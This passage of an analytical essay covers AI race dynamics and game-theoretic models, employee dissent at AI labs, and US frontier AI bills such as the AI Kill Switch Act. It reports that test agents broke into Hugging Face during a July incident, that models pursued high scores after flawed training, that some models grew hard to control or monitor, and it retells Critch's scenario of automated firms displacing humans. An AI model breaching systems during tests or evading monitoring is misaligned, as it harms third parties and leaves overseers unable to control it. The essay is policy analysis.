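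Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective. Structural risk is danger that arises from how AI and its surroundings shape each other. AI can make its surroundings more dangerous even when no AI system malfunctions. If it helped one country find another's missile submarines, for example, the second country might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The surroundings can also make AI more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car compare badly with competitors'. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

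This perspective implies a harder test than Johnston's, which was whether a typical replacement would have done the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would stay much the same even if one person or company behaved differently. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Many specialists think competition between developers is one of the largest dangers of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competition tied for the highest expected severity. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent if companies and governments carried on as before, and at between 5 and 10 per cent with practical safeguards. Either a million deaths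 or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe. These figures summarise opinions, so they can't show how competition would cause harm.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out one way it could. In their model, $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. The larger $\mu$ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
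- Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$. The number $e$ is the teams' enmity. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

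Suppose there are two teams, $\mu$ is 1.5 and enmity is 1. Neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

Now one team lowers its safety level to 0.97. Its chance of winning rises by about 2 percentage points (0.03 divided by 1.5), to 52 per cent. Its chance of building an AI that works is 52 per cent times 0.97, or 50.4 per cent, which is slightly better than before. The other team can do the same sum. Both keep cutting until a further small cut would cost as much as it gains:

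$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

The left side is the benefit of a better chance of winning, and the right side is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Here the safety level settles at 0.75, so the winner causes a disaster one time in four. Each team still wins half the time, but its chance of winning without a disaster has fallen from 50 to 37.5 per cent, though neither team made a mistake or wanted to take risks.

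The table shows the chance of disaster for other numbers of teams, levels of enmity and amounts of information, with $\mu$ still at 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

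More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, the winner among many teams is likely to be so capable that it doesn't need to skimp on safety. With $\mu$ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on how far ahead of the runner-up it is. If it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1, any safety level above 0.3 would let the runner-up overtake it by cutting its own safety and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster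 70 per cent. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent the trust that teams need to reach an agreement, so the result isn't a simple argument for secrecy.

### What one careful team could change

All the teams in this model are alike, so the danger can't come from anyone's character. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test requires one team to behave differently. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but their rules are enough to work it out.

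If one of the two teams with enmity 1 publicly commits to complete safety and its rival believes it, the rival has a better chance of winning safely and so has more to lose by taking risks. The rival's best choice is then a safety level of about 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls from 25 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. The committed team's chance of success also rises, from 37.5 to about 44 per cent. If the rival doesn't believe the promise and stays at 0.75, the chance of disaster falls only to 16 per cent, and the committed team's chance of success drops to 35 per cent.

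With five teams, the same commitment lowers the chance of disaster only from 70 to 62 per cent, because the other four are still racing one another. It also cuts the committed team's chance of winning from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the danger is structural in a five-team race but depends heavily on each team's decisions in a two-team race. Much therefore depends on how many companies are really in contention and whether they can make promises that rivals believe.

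### People in an artificial race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people ran a race of this general kind for money. The main analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and paid more straight away. From the fifth round on, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

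Only the winner of the race risked losing their earnings by taking unsafe steps. A winner who had taken only unsafe steps had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything they had earned in the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had taken unsafe steps half the time faced half that risk.

The table gives a player's average points in a race of nine rounds, which is the expected length.

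| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take only safe steps | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both take only unsafe steps | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player takes one unsafe step and the rival takes none | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single unsafe step is tempting in every version because it can win the race at little risk. If both players keep taking unsafe steps, they do badly in the two riskier versions. In the 10 per cent version, they do slightly better than if they had both played safe, so unsafe play there is hardly a failure.

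Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they took unsafe steps. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both versions took unsafe steps 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble didn't predict how they played.

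The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, and people in it took unsafe steps 64 per cent of the time. This increase was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent version but only 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced.

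Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to match each other. The odds of an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe step as after a safe one. A player with a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe after a safe step would therefore have about a 70 per cent chance after an unsafe one. But the effect was much smaller in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, and it just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). That type of analysis allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. A cleaner test would look only at the second round, because a rival's first step can't be a response to anything the player did.

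The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play. When both players had just taken safe steps, the one who was behind was more likely to take an unsafe step next. This difference was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). After taking an unsafe step themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to take another than players who were behind.

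The experiment gives a structural explanation only limited support. It counts against the idea that unsafe play comes from a few people who love risk, though one choice among six gambles is a crude measure of risk appetite. People who started with an unsafe step also tended to take more of them later, so individuals may have differed in ways the gambles didn't capture. More importantly, every participant competed against a rival for a prize. To show that competition caused the unsafe steps, the researchers would have needed a version in which people played alone or shared the prize. The stakes also differ, since an unsafe winner in this game ruins only themselves, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model harms everyone.

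### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more broadly that some processes tend to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

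His more serious example is an imaginary "production web". Companies adopt AI software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer follow what they are doing or stop them. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to survive.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose business. The ending is the same each time because competition rewards whoever automates next. If one company refuses, another gains the advantage and the process continues.

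That is a clear account of how such a process would work, but it is weak evidence that one exists, since Critch wrote all the endings himself. Better evidence would come from cases where one company gave up a role and another took it. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic rejected the US Defense Department's terms on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Anthropic's models. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say the deal leaves broad room for military use.

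A few months later the two companies seemed to swap places. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over possible cybersecurity dangers. Anthropic, usually the more cautious in public, said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

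These events look a lot like Critch's walkers, who change places while the group keeps moving. But the delay and the limits on Astra were real changes that people at OpenAI chose. Two episodes also can't show what usually happens, especially since the public may never hear about a company that quietly holds something back.

Critch wants both to reduce the competitive pressure, which he sees as a task for society, and to have developers build AI systems that strongly prefer not to push humans aside. He also notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, so it doesn't have to lower them.

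### The case for naming particular people

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, emphasizes particular actors. In the Burlington Gazette interview *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he attributes the path towards collapse to "agents of doom", meaning large corporations and other powerful groups that produce catastrophic risks. His institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quotes him as tracing nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

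Kemp also thinks that this kind of power calls for rulers who are narcissistic, psychopathic or manipulative, and he applies those labels to three current heads of state. This part of his argument is weaker, because he can't diagnose people from a distance and would need evidence that others in the same offices would have chosen differently. If powerful positions attract or reward such people, the structure is partly to blame for who fills them, as it was at the trading firm that promoted its biggest risk-takers.

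Kemp's point about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. When a handful of executives and officials decide what to build and how fast, each of them has far more influence than a driver in a traffic jam or a shopper in a market. The two-team race shows how much one participant's decision can matter. Kemp's remedy, checks on power, needn't conflict with a structural explanation, because such checks are part of a system's structure. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated competition among the gravest risks but still held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI's dangers.

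Leaders of AI companies often reply that their rivals force them to continue. An AI researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The fear can be sincere, but if every company believes its competitors are less responsible than it is, most of them must be wrong.

Talk of a race can also help create one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite 2018 work by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on how such rhetoric may undermine cooperation. The race model suggests how, because enmity depends partly on what teams believe about each other. Suppose political leaders convince each of two teams that the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25 per cent, although the technology hasn't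 changed.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the belief that AI will inevitably end in doom as both false and self-fulfilling. Yet in the same essay he calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. That belief could be self-fulfilling too, since a company that thinks nobody will slow down has little reason to propose a slowdown. Amodei later backed an industry-wide slowdown, which suggests that at least part of what kept developers from slowing down was their leaders' beliefs about what was possible.

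### Employees who doubt their own companies

If competition can push a company's leaders to act against their wishes, it can presumably do the same to its staff. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most powerful models for internal use.

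Researchers and employees also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profit over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the dangers were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

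Mills's sources were anonymous and weren't a random sample, so nobody can tell from the report whether "many" means a tenth of the staff or most of them. If the account is roughly right, the companies kept training even though large numbers of informed people had serious doubts, and replacing one worried researcher with another would have made no difference. Replacing a chief executive might still have made a difference, because the researchers didn't have a chief executive's authority.

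Several employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned in protest, but both companies have continued to build more capable models. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left with a letter saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

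Resignations could even make a company less cautious, if the most worried people leave and the rest make the decisions. The researcher whom Fortune quoted said that employees are more concerned the more senior they are, which is some reason to doubt that this has happened so far. If he is right, the companies' leaders can't blame their decisions on a lack of worried people near the top.

Dissent seems to have had more effect once it reached people outside the companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes how members of Congress responded to Mills's report. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Unlike an employee or a single company, Congress can bind all American developers at once. But the kind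 of hearing Casar wants would be hard to hold without employees willing to be named, and Mills's sources were anonymous.

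## What AI rules change in the system

A law from Congress would make AI safer only if it changed what causes the danger. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that policymakers start by mapping the people, organisations and machines that together cause a harm. In one of its examples, Hurricane Katrina, the broken levees led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other deteriorating infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

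### A loop map of frontier AI

A simple map of frontier AI has six parts: developers' revenue, their computing power, the capability of their models, their rivals' progress, the amount of safety work, and what outsiders know about the risks. Five feedback loops connect them:

- Better models earn more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better models (reinforcing).
- Better models help their developers build the next ones (reinforcing).
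- One developer's progress pushes its rivals to speed up, which puts pressure back on the first (reinforcing).
- Signs of danger lead a developer to do more safety work and hold models back (balancing).
- Incidents teach outsiders about the risks, and customers, courts and lawmakers then press developers to take more care (balancing).

AI models already seem to contribute heavily to building their successors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI help with writing code. That would make AI responsible for about 40 per cent of the year's progress, though METR called the estimate very uncertain.

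The balancing loops are slower, and they may be getting weaker. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). If so, rising capability hides some of the signs of danger that should trigger more safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up.

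Amodei (2026) thinks there is also a helpful reinforcing loop, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that rivals copy the race to superintelligence along with the safety practices. The only evidence for the helpful loop is Amodei's own account, so nobody can say which effect is larger.

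Existing and proposed measures act on different parts of this map. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Information | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Information, with fines | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Information | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
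| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Information | Voluntary agreements |
| FRONTIER Act | Information, and a power to block models | Bill in the House, under revision |
| MONITOR Act | Rules | Bill in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Rules | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rules | Bill in a House committee |
| Limits on capability | Goals | Proposal from OpenAI, with no legal force |
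| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Goals | Bill in Congress |

### Thresholds and fines

Numbers are near the bottom of Meadows's list of twelve places to intervene in a system, but they can determine whom a law covers. New York's RAISE Act applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer at the threshold takes in that much revenue in under 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its plans.

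Other measures count the computing used in training. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, as did a failed bill in Utah. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on a statement by the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. A duty that applied model by model would therefore not cover most of them. A duty on any developer that has trained a model above the threshold would work better, because one large model would make the whole company subject to it.

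The threshold will also cover less as training becomes more efficient. If developers halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes a quarter of that. A fixed threshold would then exempt models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. This would happen even if nobody cheated, though a company near the threshold would have a reason to stay below it, as with emissions disclosure.

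### What outsiders get to know

California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York will allow only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. These laws should speed up the feedback loop that depends on what outsiders know about risk, but the deadlines matter only once a company has noticed an incident. OpenAI didn't connect July's break-in at Hugging Face to its own tests until after Hugging Face had announced it.

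A rise in reports will be hard to interpret, as it was in Danish aviation. A regulator could get some idea of what it means by comparing developers' reports with victims' reports. If a victim reports an incident and the developer doesn't, that is evidence that the developer either failed to detect it or concealed it.

Audits add a check on what companies publish. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but they don't begin until 2028. The federal government is instead relying on a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it with President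 Trump in September. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than a reader of its safety framework. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says six METR staff have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with METR and three other organisations, and it may redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

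Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, because it might have helped competitors. That worry is reasonable, but outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the redacted evidence and, unlike METR, would not depend on the company's goodwill for access.

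Companies can comply with all these rules on paper. The Knight Institute's essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that corporate routines can filter out the risk information that a regulation is meant to reveal. A developer's staff may turn a broad duty to assess catastrophic risk into a form they can fill in without talking to the engineers. Paper compliance is harder when a law requires figures that an auditor can check, such as how long staff took to respond to each serious alert.

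### Rules on releasing and using models

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, so they couldn't profit from its release until it was approved. But if the rule covered only release, a company could still train the model and use it internally to build the next one. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of July's attack.

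Amodei's legislative proposals would close this gap. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and authorities to be able to block either step.

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators in AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would presumably have made OpenAI liable for the attack on Hugging Face, but the direct harm was small, so the damages might have been small too. The evaluators, by contrast, could act on a near miss. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until the middle of 2028.

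Another of Amodei's proposals would change a delay in the system by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. In the simplest case, each model builds the next, and that work can't start until the wait ends. The table shows how many models a year a developer could produce in that case.

| Days needed to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
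|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 4.6 |

A 75-day wait cuts a developer's output by less than a third when a model takes six months to build, but by more than 90 per cent when it takes five days. The developer can't produce more than about five models a year, however fast AI research becomes. The wait therefore works like the fishing port's rising licence fee. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

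Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, with an exemption for security and safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company decides which research is exempt, and that outsiders can't check. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, because nobody outside the company had seen the original date. A legally required wait would need an inspector with access to the company's computing records. It would also need a definition of "much more capable" that a developer couldn't get around by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

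### How a rule can fail before it starts

Political resistance has stopped some rules altogether. A Utah bill written by a Republican would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition, but died in the state Senate after the White House, also Republican, wrote to the Senate's majority leader calling it "unfixable".

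A federal law can also override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would have barred states from setting their own requirements for audits and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues say the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

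Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take over Congress in January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the Democratic majorities at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

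### A shutdown power, from text to effect

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or a shutdown.

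The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the bill applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The table applies the main provisions to the attack.

| What the bill provides | What happened in July | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| It covers systems that companies offer to others | About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased model | Most of the agents would have fallen outside the bill |
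| It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | The agents were taking a test | The attack might not have counted as an incident |
| Companies must report within 15 days | The break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its tests on 20 July | A report could have arrived as late as 4 August |
| Companies must be able to shut systems down | OpenAI could stop its tests but didn't know about the break-in | The ability to stop would have made little difference |

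So the bill would probably have done almost nothing about the incident that prompted it. In Leveson's terms, the bill guarantees a command, but OpenAI lacked the feedback to know it should give one. The revenue test creates another gap because, read literally, it exempts a model in its first year on the market, since the model earned nothing the year before. The department could perhaps avoid this by treating successive versions as one system.

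The penalties are larger than New York's, reaching $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A system that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the ordinary maximum would exceed its revenue. For a system that earns $50 billion a year, the same penalty would be about 1.5 per cent of daily revenue.

Better drafting could fix most of these problems. The bill could cover internal models and any test in which an agent reaches outside systems. It could also require a first report within 72 hours, as New York does, and continuous monitoring of the most dangerous tests. With those changes, OpenAI would have had to watch the July test as it ran and might have stopped it before the break-in.

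### Limits on how capable AI may become

Some proposals would change developers' goals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could move past each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, so their goal would in effect be to keep models' capabilities within what people can control, rather than to build the most capable model possible.

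Somebody then has to measure capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the test text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically assigned the right token a probability of 37 per cent. A later model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 per cent.

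Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's figures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses later reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家 gives the figures Kaplan uses for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

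| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and notes that developers use different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

A limit on loss might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Capping perplexity would therefore cut the pace by about half at most. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' models, especially once a cap gives those companies a reason to focus entirely on other kinds of training.

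Kaplan also worries about that shift, because badly designed reinforcement learning can train models to pursue high scores. This apparently happened with OpenAI's research model before the July attack.

Developers could also game the measure directly. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any word containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other model. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. A company would find it harder to game all of these at once.

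Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

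Companies couldn't satisfy the ban with paperwork, but its success depends on the list of traits. If the list is too broad, the law bans useful models already on sale, and if it is too narrow, developers can build something just outside it. An American ban would also do little about work abroad without agreements with other countries. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

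### What complexity researchers propose

Some researchers study AI as a complex system, one with so many interacting parts that its behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that governments must be able to act early, on a large scale and with incomplete information. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They also want rules that change as evidence comes in.

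Kolt and colleagues found that several prominent frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, already provide for changes but don't specify what information should trigger them. Making rules easy to change also carries the risk that they will be revoked, as happened in January 2025, when President Biden's successor revoked his 2023 order on AI.

In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues identify computing power and training data as high-leverage points. They propose public computing centres, so that a few rich companies don't control AI, and favour a global observatory to track incidents and assess risks. The observatory would strengthen the feedback loop that depends on what outsiders know, though it would need companies and governments to share their information.

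Hugo Paz, an engineer at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, focuses on how companies respond to rules. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), he predicts that they will redesign products to fit a safer legal category, move risky work to places with weaker rules, or shift the risk to customers. He suggests simulating these responses before passing a law.

Nobody seems to have tested these proposals on an actual AI rule. The method that Paz (2025) recommends in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* comes from research on why engineering students drop out. He argues that students adapt to a curriculum much as companies adapt to regulation. But companies can lobby to change a law or move abroad to avoid it, and students have no similar options, so the method's success with students is weak evidence that it would work for AI companies. Paz says that AI rules are too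 new, and the data too scattered, for a comparable study.

New laws in California, New York and Illinois are introducing similar duties at different times, so researchers could record incidents, staffing and response times now and compare them later. The comparison would be imperfect because the same few companies operate in all three states and will probably follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

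### How far to trust the map

Two people can use the same map of a system and recommend opposite changes. LaForge and colleagues would spread computing power to more developers because they worry about concentrated power. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the AI race, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. Both may be right about the danger they address. The choice between them depends on which danger is worse, and a more careful map of the system's feedback loops won't settle that.

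The map also omits the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, so every measure that slows AI looks like an improvement. A developer's map might give those benefits their own loop and leave out what outsiders know.

Changes near the top of Meadows's list can take the longest and do the most damage if they are wrong. In *From Intelligence to Wisdom*, s1m0n sorts AI safety work by her list and concedes that changing goals is slower, more abstract and perhaps less tractable than changing rules or numbers. If New York's 72-hour deadline proves too short, the legislature can lengthen it, but a mistaken ban could prevent years of useful research, and a mistaken limit could reassure people about dangerous models.

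Assigning simple duties to named people may therefore help sooner. A short law could require every developer to name who is responsible for the four duties that Carlucci and colleagues found unassigned in public safety documents, such as pausing a model when confidence in it falls. Legislators wouldn't have to define superintelligence or choose a measure of capability, and an auditor could easily check whether the company had complied.

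A proposal from Representative Pramila Jayapal includes duties of this kind. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), each company would need an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company is safe and complies with the rules. The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and most of it concerns breaking up and licensing the industry, but the duties could pass separately.

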